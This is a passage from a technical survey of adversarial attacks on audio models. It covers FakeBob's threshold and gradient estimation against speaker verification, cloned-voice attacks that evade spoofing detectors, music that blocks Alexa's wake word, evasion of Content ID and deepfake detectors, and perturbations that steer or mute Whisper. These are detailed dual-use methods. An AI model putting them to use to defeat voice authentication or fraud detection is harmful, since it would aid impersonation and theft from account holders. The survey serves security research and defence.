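score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between u and v. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold θ.

Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine speakers. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) report error rates for a system they built with Kaldi, whose scores are not cosines and can exceed 1. With a threshold of 1.45, the system accepted 11% of impostors and rejected 1% of genuine speakers. At 1.75, both rates were 2.2%. Researchers often compare systems by their equal error rate, which is the value at which these two rates match.

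Speaker verification checks whether a recording matches one claimed identity, while speaker identification compares the recording with every enrolled speaker. A closed-set identification system always picks the speaker with the highest score. An open-set system picks that speaker only if the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. A customer's two enrolment recordings give (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 1), so the voiceprint is their average, (2, 2, 1). An attacker's recording gives (2, −1, 2). The voiceprint and the attacker's vector both have length 3, and their dot product is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the score is 4/9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the system rejects the attacker.

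The attacker then adds a perturbation that moves the embedding to u = (2, 0, 2). Now u · v = 6 and the length of u is 2.83, so the score is 6 / (3 × 2.83) = 0.71, and the system accepts the recording. The altered recording would still score 0.94 against the attacker's unaltered one, but the system doesn't compare the two.

The perturbation can be quiet because its effect is spread over many samples. A four-second recording has 64,000 samples, so if the effects of changing them add up, each change has to raise the score by only 0.000004 on average.

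### Why a score is easier to attack than a transcript

An attack on speaker verification has to raise a single score, whereas an attack that aims for a chosen transcript has to get every character right. Any part of the recording can contribute to the score, and a large gain in one part makes up for a small gain in another. The score also changes smoothly, so an attacker who can see it knows whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding.

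Kreuk and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They had full access to the model and used a single step of the fast gradient sign method, which Carlini and Wagner had found too crude to produce a chosen transcript. Across two speech datasets and two types of features, the attack raised the share of impostor recordings that the system wrongly accepted from between 1.5% and 11% to between 70% and 95%.

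The systems made the right decision on only 82% to 88% of unaltered recordings. The attack changed the features rather than the sound, so Kreuk and colleagues rebuilt playable waveforms from the altered features and tested them on other models. False acceptances rose from 12% to 46% on a model trained on different speech, and from 16% to 46% on one that used different features.

Listeners correctly matched a clip to the original or the altered version only 54% of the time. However, the "original" had gone through the same imperfect reconstruction as the altered version, which may have masked some of the perturbation.

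### FakeBob: estimating the threshold and the gradient

FakeBob, the attack in *Who is Real Bob?*, needs no access to the model. The attacker submits recordings and sees the decision and the score, but not the threshold. For verification, FakeBob minimizes

f(x) = max(θ − S(x), −κ)

where S(x) is the score and κ is a safety margin. With κ = 0, the search stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold. A larger κ makes the perturbation louder but more likely to work on other systems. For open-set identification, the score also has to beat those of all the other enrolled people.

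FakeBob first has to estimate θ:

1. Submit a recording that the system rejects, and note its score. The threshold must be higher.
2. Raise the guess by a tenth of that first score.
3. Alter the recording until its score reaches the guess or the system accepts it.
4. If the system still rejects it, return to step 2. If it accepts, use the current score as the estimate.

When the true threshold was 1.45, the estimate was 1.47. All ten estimates in the test were slightly too high, which is safer for an attacker than too low, and none took longer than 13.4 minutes.

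FakeBob estimates the gradient using 25 random noise patterns. It submits the recording with each pattern added and with each pattern subtracted, which takes 50 queries. It then weights each pattern by the difference between its two scores and adds the weighted patterns together. The sum approximates the gradient for every sample in the recording at once, and the search moves in the direction that raises the score.

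| System | Task | Attacker sees | Success | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, two statistical models | Verification | Scores | 99% | 31–32 dB |
| Kaldi, neural network | Verification | Scores | 100% | 32 dB |
| Talentedsoft (commercial) | Verification | Scores | 100% | – |
| Microsoft Azure | Open-set identification | Decision only | 26% | 6.8 dB |
| Microsoft Azure | Verification | Decision only | 1 of 200 | About 9 dB |

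Talentedsoft's system wrongly accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostors, yet all 100 attacks on it succeeded, averaging no more than 2,500 queries. Taori and colleagues' attack on DeepSpeech failed for most recordings even with up to 300,000 queries. The systems are too different for an exact comparison, but the large gap suggests that a score is much easier to attack than a transcript.

Azure returned no scores, so Chen and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one of their own models and relied on them transferring to Azure. A louder perturbation, with an SNR of 2.2 dB, raised the attack's success rate on identification from 26% to 34%. Azure's verification service rejected 190 of 200 examples with the message "error, too noisy". It accepted one of the other ten, which the paper reports as a success rate of 10%, but the rate over all 200 attempts is 0.5%. The abstract's figure of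 99% on commercial systems therefore applies to Talentedsoft, not to Azure.

The Azure service may no longer exist. Bedhiafi (2025) wrote in a Microsoft forum that the company had announced it would retire the service on 30 September 2025.

A stricter threshold gave little protection against FakeBob. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold on the Kaldi system from 1.45 to 1.75, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time, and the average number of rounds rose only from 84 to 120. Impersonating someone of the other gender took 135 rounds on the same system, compared with 31 for someone of the same gender.

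### Other models and loudspeakers

Chen and colleagues also played their examples through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a phone. They allowed a louder perturbation and a larger κ rather than simulating rooms, and this lowered the SNR to between 6 and 10 dB. Against an open-set identification system, all the examples worked from 1 metre, 70% from 2 metres, 40% from 4 metres and 10% from 8 metres.

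One of the statistical models rejected 62% of genuine recordings after playback but accepted every adversarial one. This is probably because the safety margin pushes an adversarial recording's score well above the threshold, while a genuine speaker's score may only just reach it.

The examples worked on Azure in 70% of cases when played through the air, but Chen and colleagues played only the 26% that had already worked as files. About 18% of all the examples would therefore work through the air.

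Listeners heard noise in these louder examples in 85% of cases, compared with 11% for normal recordings and 20% for quieter examples that failed when played back. The paper reports that listeners couldn't tell the speakers of normal and adversarial recordings apart, but that test was not very sensitive, because only 54% recognized two normal recordings of the same person as the same voice.

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* computed adversarial examples on four neural speaker models and tested each example on all of them. Examples computed on a single model worked on the others in 11% to 78% of cases, while examples computed to fool three models at once worked on the fourth in 67% to 89%. Attacks that make a speech recognizer output a chosen transcript rarely transfer this well between separately trained recognizers.

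The study also played the examples through three loudspeakers to three phones. All the examples computed with full access to the ECAPA model still worked against it, but the success rate against RawNet fell from 100% to 33.5%. RawNet learns its own features from the waveform, while the other models use MFCCs, and the study suggests that learned features are more sensitive to distortion from playback.

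To compensate, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the sound of particular loudspeakers and phones, and used it while computing the perturbation. This doubled the success rate on RawNet to 66.9%. For examples made with the other three models and tested on ECAPA, the rate rose from 57.8% to 75.8%. The phones were only 30 cm from the loudspeakers in a soundproof studio, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work in a normal room.

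QFA2SR, a 2023 attack that uses no queries, worked on commercial services and voice assistants. The earlier AdvPulse attack fooled a speaker identification model with a half-second sound.

### Replayed, cloned and altered voices

An attacker can also use a voice that sounds like the victim's. A replay attack plays a recording of the victim. Speech synthesis, or voice cloning, produces new sentences in the victim's voice from text, and voice conversion makes another person's speech sound like the victim's. All three may also fool human listeners. An adversarial perturbation instead raises the system's score for the victim while listeners still hear the original speaker.

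Whether an attack is harder to notice in a copy of the victim's voice or in a stranger's voice depends on who is listening. Chen and colleagues point out that victims may become suspicious if they overhear a copy of their own voice, but a stranger's voice would not make them suspicious in this way. However, a stranger's voice would reveal the attack to a bank that reviews the recording after a disputed payment.

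Criminals already use cloned voices. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 case in which thieves used a copy of a company director's voice to help steal about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates. The call deceived people rather than speaker verification software.

Systems can stop simple replay attacks by asking the caller to say a random phrase. In principle, an attacker could take a recording of the victim and alter it so that the speech recognizer outputs the requested phrase. The altered recording would still have to match the victim's voice.

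In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how recognizable the speaker's voice remained after such a change. They used the Carlini–Wagner method to make DeepSpeech output 16 target phrases, then compared the altered recordings with the originals using two speaker models. The table shows how often the models still recognized the speaker when the threshold was set to accept 0.1% of impostors.

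| Target transcript | ECAPA | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 100% | 100% |
| "open the door" | 100% | 100% |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 99% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 97% | 98% |
| "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" | 84% | 96% |
| A 19-word sentence about a wizard and a frog | 44% | 72% |

Short commands leave the voice recognizable, but long sentences often do not. Dar and colleagues conclude that the sounds in the target phrase matter too, and that hissing sounds and groups of consonants weaken the match most. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the effect of length. The phrase about the sea fish consists largely of hissing sounds, yet the voice stayed almost perfectly recognizable. "Pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs" is slightly longer than the "glib jocks" phrase and did better on ECAPA, but by only two recordings out of 95.

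Differences in perturbation volume also complicate the comparison. SNRs ranged from about 40 dB down to 15 dB, and a longer transcript generally needs a louder perturbation. A fair test of the phonetic effect would compare phrases of equal length at the same SNR.

### Attacks that also defeat spoofing detectors

Because a good clone can pass speaker verification, some systems add a spoofing detector, a classifier that separates live human speech from synthetic speech. The caller then has to match the voice, say the right words and pass the detector. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) attacks all three checks at once. It assumes that the attacker sees only whether the system accepts, has seconds to answer and gets only a few attempts. FakeBob would fail under these conditions because it needs thousands of queries and, according to *Adversarial attacks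 and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), several minutes per example.

Kassis and Hengartner alter cloned speech, which usually passes the checks on the voice and the words, to fool the detector of synthetic speech. They suspected that detectors rely on incidental differences between human and synthetic speech. Synthetic speech often has unnaturally silent pauses, lacks the faint echo of a room and contains noise from the software that generated it.

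The attack copies silence from a genuine recording, shortens gaps between words, adds a slight echo and replaces the machine noise with more natural noise. It also strengthens the middle frequencies, where the researchers expected detectors to be less accurate. Finally, it adds a small adversarial perturbation, computed on the attacker's own speaker model, to bring the voice closer to the victim's. The process takes about four seconds and uses no queries.

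Removing all the silence did not work because it made the detectors more likely to reject any recording, including genuine speech. Recordings apparently need some natural silence to pass as human.

The tests covered 14 detectors, five speaker verification systems and two commercial transcription services. The highest success rate against a complete system was 99% within six attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 54% of the time. The attack also worked over the telephone network.

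University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports a 99% attack success rate against some of the less sophisticated systems. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate* reports a success rate of 10% for a single four-second attack on Amazon Connect's voice authentication, and over 40% within thirty seconds.

These tests did not include a commercial spoofing detector. Amazon's service did not have one at the time, and the companies that Kassis and Hengartner contacted did not reply. The researchers also selected 474 high-quality clones after listening to a few thousand, so an attacker with an average clone would probably do worse.

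Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, also start from cloned speech but change only its quiet parts. Their attack either silences these parts or fills them with values based on louder sounds nearby. It then uses the system's responses to choose how quiet a part must be and how many such parts to change. These are the success rates against a speaker model and a detector together:

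| Attack and speaker model | RawNet2 detector | RawGAT-ST detector | RawPC-Darts detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIA, x-vector | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| SMIA, DeepSpeaker | 59% | 71% | 30% |
| 2023 attack, x-vector | – | 14% | 10% |

The 82% is the only result for combined systems in the abstract, but the same detector stopped 70% of the attacks when used with DeepSpeaker. Kamel and colleagues explain that a change strong enough to fool this detector can also weaken the match with the victim's voice.

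The comparison with the 2023 attack is not quite fair either, because SMIA can make up to 100 queries for each of its three ways of changing the sound, while the older attack makes none. A bank that locks an account after six failures would usually stop an attack that needs so many attempts, unless the attacker could practise on a copy of the system.

### Defenses for speaker models

Chen and colleagues tested FakeBob against four defenses borrowed from speech recognition. A median filter, which replaces each sample with the middle value of its neighbours, stopped nearly all the quiet examples. But at that strength, the filter made the system reject at least 35% of genuine speakers, up from 4%, and it did not stop examples with a larger safety margin. Slightly reducing the sampling rate cut the success rate of quiet examples from 99% to 17% but had no effect on those with the larger margin.

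Both defenses did worse against an adaptive attack, in which FakeBob queried the defended system directly. With the median filter, the attack succeeded for 90% of recordings within 250 rounds, although the hardest ones took up to 15,000. The reduced sampling rate made the attack easier, and it succeeded for 100% of recordings within 200 rounds. Chen and colleagues suspect that the lower rate made the speaker model less accurate.

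The other two defenses were unsuitable for speaker recognition. Coarsely rounding the audio samples caused the voice activity detector to discard every recording as silence. The other method transcribes the first part of a recording and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. This can reveal an attack that changes the transcribed words, but FakeBob does not change them, so the method did no better than guessing.

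Random phrases are more promising against FakeBob because the attacker has to compute a new example while the system waits, but they don't stop a fast cloning attack. Liveness checks detect physical signs of a human speaker, such as the puff of breath that reaches a nearby microphone. Chen and colleagues recommended these checks but did not test them, and Kassis and Hengartner consider them less practical because they depend on the device and the position of the microphone. Kassis and Hengartner also tried defenses designed for their own attack. Combining these defenses weakened the attack, but it remained effective.

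Another approach is to detect the perturbation. A common method rebuilds the recording with a vocoder, which tends to remove the perturbation, and checks whether the speaker score changes much. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* tested this method on about 547,000 adversarial recordings from its own dataset, most of them played through loudspeakers. The method missed 30% of the recordings. It computes the scores with its own speaker model, so removing a perturbation made for a different model may hardly change them.

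The study's own detector learns only from genuine speech and does not use speaker scores. It fits a sphere around this speech in feature space and treats anything outside as an attack. It also aligns the features of audiobook speech with those of noisier YouTube recordings, so that it does not mistake background noise for an attack. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for the vocoder method.

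The detector's false alarm rate is still too high for a bank. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of the audiobook recordings and 19.9% of the YouTube recordings, and phone calls are probably more like the YouTube recordings. The attacks in the dataset also targeted only the speaker models. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could add a penalty for leaving the detector's sphere and search for a perturbation that fools both the detector and the speaker model, but the study did not test such an attack.

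## Attacks on wake words, sound recognition, music matching and fake-voice detection

Many audio systems output a label or a match instead of a transcript, such as a music genre, a detected wake word, a song in a catalogue or a warning that a voice is synthetic. *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) adapted an attack on image classifiers to networks that sort music into ten genres, three years before Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output sentences they had chosen.

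The method carried over easily from image classifiers because these networks also pick one label from a fixed list. If a network scores a clip 4.1 for "jazz" and 3.6 for "blues", the attacker only has to close a gap of 0.5. The usual loss is −log p(y), where y is the chosen label, and the attacker doesn't have to handle alignment or a decoder. But a clip can have any length, so the system has to combine its outputs over time. Many networks also receive a spectrogram, which an attacker can't edit as freely as a picture.

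Two of the attacks below worked on deployed products, one on an Amazon Echo and the other on YouTube and the music recognition service AudioTag. The remaining results come from research models.

### Spectrograms that no sound can produce

The genre classifiers used frames of 1,024 samples, with a new frame starting every 512 samples, so nearly every sample belongs to two frames. An attacker who changes the magnitudes in the spectrogram directly can create two frames with different values for the samples they share.

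Suppose each frame has two samples and overlaps the next by one. The Fourier transform of a frame (a, b) has magnitudes |a + b| and |a − b|, so the recording 4, 2, 3 has magnitudes 6 and 2 in its first frame, and 5 and 1 in its second. The attacker raises the 5 to 6. Ignoring signs, the second frame must now contain 2.5 and 3.5, while the first must still contain 4 and 2. The frames share the middle sample, and no value of it fits both, so no recording has this spectrogram.

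Kereliuk and colleagues therefore corrected the spectrogram after each gradient step. They combined the altered magnitudes with the original phases, converted the result to a waveform and computed that waveform's spectrogram. In the example, the middle sample is 2 in the first frame and 2.5 in the second. Averaging them produces the recording 4, 2.25, 3.5, whose magnitudes are 6.25 and 1.75 in the first frame and 5.75 and 1.25 in the second. The attacker wanted a 6 and got 5.75, and the other three magnitudes changed too.

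An attack on the waveform computes the gradient through the spectrogram to the individual audio samples, so each step produces a real sound. Changing the spectrogram directly is simpler and lets the attacker reuse methods for images, but the altered spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound. The success rate therefore means little unless researchers measure it after converting the spectrogram back to sound.

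Even with the repair, the attack worked well on a network that classified single 46-millisecond frames and averaged the results. The network's accuracy on Latin music fell from 63% to 3%, with a mean SNR of 37.8 dB. A convolutional network that processed 2.35 seconds at a time was harder to fool. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 21%, even though the perturbations were louder, with about a third of the music's amplitude (an SNR of 9.6 dB).

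Kereliuk and colleagues also altered ten excerpts to try to make a frame-by-frame network assign each one to every genre in turn. This worked in all but one case. They could hear the changes but considered the distortion very minor.

The genre classifiers were not very reliable even without an attack. A system built on one of these networks scored 81% when the same artists could appear in the training and test sets. It scored 49% after the researchers removed faulty and duplicate recordings and kept the artists separate, so it had probably learned to recognize particular artists or recordings as well as genres.

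### One perturbation for many everyday sounds

Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, attacked five networks that sort city sounds, such as sirens, dog barks and gun shots, into ten classes. These networks take the waveform as input, so the inconsistency problem does not arise. The attacker has full access to the model and looks for one perturbation that works on any clip. For a chosen label, the search minimizes the following loss over batches of clips:

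loudness of δ + c · max(highest score among the other labels − score of the chosen label, −κ)

The loudness is in decibels, and κ is a safety margin like the one in FakeBob. Neekhara and colleagues had built their universal perturbation for DeepSpeech by adding up small changes, one recording at a time. Abdoli and colleagues compared their own method with a greedy one similar to Neekhara's, using 1,000 training clips for each.

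| Method | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 67–90% | 41–89% |
| Minimizing the loss above | 85–97% | 83–92% |

These success rates are for new clips, and the ranges cover the five networks. With the better method, the mean SNR was between 19 and 30 dB. One perturbation made a network label 90% of the test clips as gun shots. Even a perturbation computed from a single clip produced the chosen label for 60% of the others.

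However, the perturbations transferred poorly to other networks. Those made with the better method produced the chosen label in only 10% to 25% of cases, and with ten classes, about one clip in ten would get that label anyway. The perturbations also did not work well through a loudspeaker. Listeners noticed the noise but still recognized the original sounds.

The same method reduced the accuracy of a competition-winning model for spoken commands to 19%. Random guessing among the model's 32 possible outputs would be right about 3% of the time, though Abdoli and colleagues describe the 19% result as close to random guessing.

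### Background music that blocks a wake word

A voice assistant ignores commands until it detects its wake word. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) composed guitar-like music that prevents an Amazon Echo from detecting "Alexa". The wake-word detector is a better target than the speech recognizer behind it because the detector must be small enough to run on the device and Amazon updates it much less often. Amazon had also published the detector's design, so Li and colleagues could build a surrogate model and rely on the attack transferring to the Echo.

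They did not add a free-form perturbation. Each note starts as a short burst of random samples, and every later sample is a weakened average of two samples from about one period earlier:

y[n] = γ · (y[n − D] + y[n − D − 1]) / 2

D is the sampling rate divided by the pitch, so a 200 Hz note at 16,000 samples a second has D = 80. The factor γ makes the note fade. The sound depends smoothly on each note's pitch and volume, so the attacker can adjust both by gradient descent, keeping the note lengths fixed. The attacker maximizes the detector's average error across simulated rooms. Without the simulated rooms, the attack did not work on the Echo.

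Two people said "Alexa" at about 70 dB from several positions while a laptop played the music. Each figure in the table is the share of 90 attempts in which the Echo responded, calculated by adding up the counts that Li and colleagues report.

| Music level | Laptop at 1.4 m | Laptop at 1.9 m | Laptop at 2.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dB | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| 60 dB | 0% | 11% | 19% |
| 50 dB | 17% | 24% | 28% |
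| 40 dB | 37% | 39% | 43% |

Loudness alone does not explain the effect, because the Echo still responded in 98% of 270 attempts when the laptop played ordinary guitar music, random notes or random synthetic music at 70 dB from 2.3 metres. The adversarial music has to overlap with the whole wake word, and it had no effect when it started a second later. Playing it in a loop avoids this timing problem, and the Echo then responded in only four of 90 attempts.

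The paper's main result is that the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 92.5% to 11%. The share of wake words detected, which fell from 92% to 10%, is a safer figure because the reported precision of 11% is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of false activations as relatively uncommon. That precision would mean about eight false activations for every correct one.

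This is good evidence that the attack worked on a real product in 2019, although the tests took place in one home. The search penalized sound above the voice's masking threshold, but a voice can't mask music that starts before it. People in the room would hear the music, so the attack depends on their finding it unremarkable, and the owner could turn it off.

### Hiding a song from copyright matching

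YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with a library of protected works. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) argue that such systems are especially vulnerable because an attacker uploading a protected song only needs the system to find no match. Most uploads match nothing, so the system has to avoid declaring a match when it is unsure. The attacker also uploads the file directly, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive a loudspeaker and a microphone.

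YouTube does not publish its music-matching method, so the researchers built a surrogate based on a published description of Shazam, an app that identifies songs. The surrogate uses the positions of peaks in the spectrogram as a fingerprint, where a peak is the strongest point in its neighbourhood. It computes the spectrogram as a layer of a neural network, so the gradient can pass back through it to the waveform.

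The obvious loss counts the peaks that the altered song shares with the original. An attacker can make it small by moving each peak to the next position, but a real system would probably tolerate such a small shift. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore look at a small and a large neighbourhood around each original peak. The penalty for that peak is

max(c − (strongest value in the large neighbourhood − strongest value in the small one), 0)

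Suppose the margin c is 1. At first the original peak, with a strength of 9, is the strongest value in both neighbourhoods, so the difference between their maximums is 0 and the penalty is 1. If the attack lowers the strongest value in the small neighbourhood to 6 while the large one contains an 8, the difference is 2 and the penalty is zero. No peak then remains near the old position. A "remix" version also adds peaks from another song, which makes the perturbation sound more natural.

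Both versions kept AudioTag and Content ID from identifying 30-second excerpts of two pop songs. The table shows the largest change to any sample, as a share of the full range of sample values.

| System | Adversarial perturbation | Random noise needed for the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 3% | 12% |
| YouTube Content ID | 10% | 32% |

The perturbation was hard to notice in the AudioTag test but quite noticeable in the YouTube test, although people could still recognize the songs immediately. The comparison with random noise shows that the attack did more than degrade the recording. But two songs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the results apply to the systems as they were in mid-2019.

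### Passing synthetic speech off as real

Some frauds depend on people believing a synthetic voice. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated executives, according to the survey by Kamel and colleagues. Synthetic speech detectors are meant to expose such fakes, and some voice authentication systems use them as an additional check. A detector labels each recording as real or fake, and the attacker wants it to label a fake one as real.

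*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) showed that white-box attacks and transferred examples both seriously threaten fake-voice detectors. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) found that feature extraction makes transfer harder, and that examples transfer better when they fool the surrogate with high confidence. In *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (2024), transfer depended on how well the target detector handled that kind of audio.

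Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, attacked detectors of synthetic singing without sending them any queries. Such detectors usually start from a self-supervised speech model and fine-tune it on real and synthetic songs. Before fine-tuning, the model's final features are useless for telling the two apart, so they presumably describe the singing itself rather than traces of synthesis. If b stands for the features before fine-tuning and d for those after it, the attack minimizes

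−cos(b(x + δ), b(x)) + γ · cos(d(x + δ), d(x))

The first term preserves the content, and the second moves the recording away from the features that marked it as fake. With γ = 1, the loss for an unaltered recording is −1 + 1 = 0. If the similarities fall to 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is −0.7. An ordinary attack only pushes the recording across the surrogate's decision boundary, and another detector's boundary may lie elsewhere.

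The attack fooled 24 detectors, built from eight speech models and three types of classifier, in 89% of cases on average. The best alternative attack averaged 76%, and ordinary projected gradient descent averaged 49%. On songs from the commercial generators Suno and Udio, the attack succeeded 78% to 96% of the time, but the detectors were research models. The attacker's surrogates used two of the detectors' eight speech models, which probably made transfer easier.

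The paper's title refers to a detour that the attack takes before each step to avoid following the surrogate too closely. Removing the detour lowered the average success rate only from 86.7% to 85.7%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the loss function.

*MixedTruth* (2026) considers recordings in which the speech and the background can each be real or synthetic. A detector that mistakes synthetic speech with a real background for real speech with a synthetic background is wrong, but it still raises an alarm. The study therefore counts an evasion as successful only if it hides the synthetic content. It also checks whether the attack preserves the words and the speaker's voice.

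An attacker can also generate speech that evades detection from the start. *FoeGlass* (2026) uses text-to-speech models to produce samples that a given detector misses. In almost all cases, these samples also evaded other detectors more often than samples generated without targeting a detector.

In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) changed the speech generator itself by training its vocoder further with an extra penalty of −log(1 − D), where D is the detector's estimated probability that the speech is fake. The output is always a real waveform, and the attack doesn't require computing a perturbation for each recording. The table shows the detectors' equal error rates, where 50% corresponds to guessing.

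| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Trained against RawNet2 | 39.1% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.9% | 43.3% | 23.3% |

AASIST was not used to train either vocoder, so its higher error rate suggests that the detectors rely partly on the same traces. However, all three detectors had learned to recognize fakes only from the ordinary vocoder's output, so any change to the vocoder might have confused them. Cui and colleagues did not test a vocoder with the same amount of extra training but no detector penalty, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from the attack.

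This attack made the speech sound better in listening tests, whereas most attacks make a recording sound worse. The speech also scored closer to real speech on an automatic measure. The detectors probably respond to flaws in the synthetic sound, so training a vocoder to fool them also removes some of those flaws.

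## Attacks on Whisper and audio-language models

Speech foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of audio, can do several tasks, unlike a genre classifier or a fake-voice detector. A setting outside the audio selects the task. Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English, and newer audio-language models follow the user's instructions. An attacker can therefore try to change the task as well as the words the model outputs.

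### The tokens that steer Whisper

Each vector that Whisper's encoder produces can draw on the whole 30-second stretch of sound, including what comes later. Besides pieces of words, the decoder's vocabulary contains special tokens that correspond to no sound. As Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, explain, a multilingual model starts from three of them:

1. a marker that opens every transcript,
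2. the language of the speech,
3. the task, which is either transcription or translation.

If nobody sets the language, Whisper estimates it from the audio. The English-only versions need just the opening marker. The decoder adds tokens until the most likely next one is the end-of-text token.

An attacker can usually edit only the sound, not these tokens. But the decoder computes each new token from both the sound and the earlier tokens, so the right sound can outweigh a setting.

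### Ordinary noise and adversarial noise

Whisper handles background noise unusually well. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it is equally robust to adversarial perturbations. With full access to the models, they used projected gradient descent to cause as many transcription errors as possible on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. They also attacked a SpeechBrain recognizer trained only on LibriSpeech for comparison. The table shows word error rates for multilingual Whisper models.

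| Model | Parameters | Clean speech | White noise, SNR 0 dB | Perturbation, SNR 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

The large model made about as many errors with the perturbation as with the white noise, which was 10,000 times as powerful.

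The small Whisper model is the fairest comparison with SpeechBrain because the two are similar in size and accuracy. Whisper's much larger and more varied training set helped a lot against white noise but hardly at all against the perturbation. Larger Whisper models were more robust to both, though a transcript with a third of its words wrong is still a poor caption.

Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The standard Carlini–Wagner attack struggled because the first token was particularly hard to change. They therefore counted it twice in the loss. With ℓᵢ for the cross-entropy of token i and m tokens in the target, the loss becomes

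L = (2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ) / (m + 1)

For a ten-token target, this raises the first token's share of the loss from 10% to 18%. The extra weight makes sense because teacher forcing doesn't account for the later errors that a wrong first token can cause.

The attack produced the exact sentence for 13 to 17 of 17 recordings on the English-only models and for 9 to 14 on the multilingual ones. With so few recordings, the ranking of individual models means little, and the loudness of the perturbations is more informative. The average SNR was about 39 to 41 dB for the English-only models, but for the multilingual models it fell steadily with model size, from 36.6 dB for the smallest to 26.6 dB for the largest. The perturbation for the large model was therefore about five times as strong as the one for the medium English-only model. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help against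 targeted attacks.

The paper states that only examples with an SNR above 30 dB count as successes, but the average SNRs for the medium and large multilingual models are below 30 dB. Their success rates must therefore include examples with louder perturbations.

### Making Whisper detect the wrong language

Whisper's language detector picks one label from a fixed list, so it is much easier to attack than the transcription of a whole sentence. Olivier and Raj attacked the detector in the medium model with only 30 steps of gradient descent, at an SNR of 45 dB. They used 100 recordings in each of seven languages and tried to make the detector output English, Tagalog or Serbian.

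The damage depended largely on how much training data Whisper had for the true language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true and the chosen language. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the error rate could reach 75% or more. For English and Italian it rose less, by 16 to 60 percentage points.

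A single universal perturbation, computed from ten recordings per language, also worked on new recordings. At an SNR of about 40 dB, it raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language. An operator who knows which language is being spoken can set it by hand, which should stop this particular attack because Whisper then skips language detection.

### A short sound that ends the transcript

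Raina and colleagues looked for a sound that would work like the end-of-text token. If a is a short segment placed before a recording xⱼ, the attack is to

maximize Σ log P(first token is end-of-text | a followed by xⱼ), summed over the training recordings, subject to the largest sample of a ≤ 0.02

Samples here run from −1 to 1, so the segment stays below 2% of full scale. It lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples.

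Raina and colleagues computed a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models, the English-only and multilingual versions of each size from tiny to medium, but did not test the large model. On new LibriSpeech recordings, the segments produced an empty transcript in 97.8% to 99.7% of cases, while a random segment of the same length had no effect. The success rate stayed above 92% on conference talks, BBC programmes and recordings by volunteers. Whisper's separate check for recordings without speech was never triggered, so the empty transcripts came from the end-of-text token.

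The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium model, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the recordings it silenced. When the attack failed, the segment still cut the transcript to 25 words on average, almost entirely by deleting words.

Results were much less consistent when Whisper translated foreign speech instead of transcribing English. The table shows how often each multilingual model produced nothing.

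| Model | English, transcribed | French, translated | German, translated | Russian, translated | Korean, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 99.5% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 98.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Raina and colleagues treat this as a test of transfer between tasks, but the language of the speech changed too. Testing transcription of French speech would show which change matters more.

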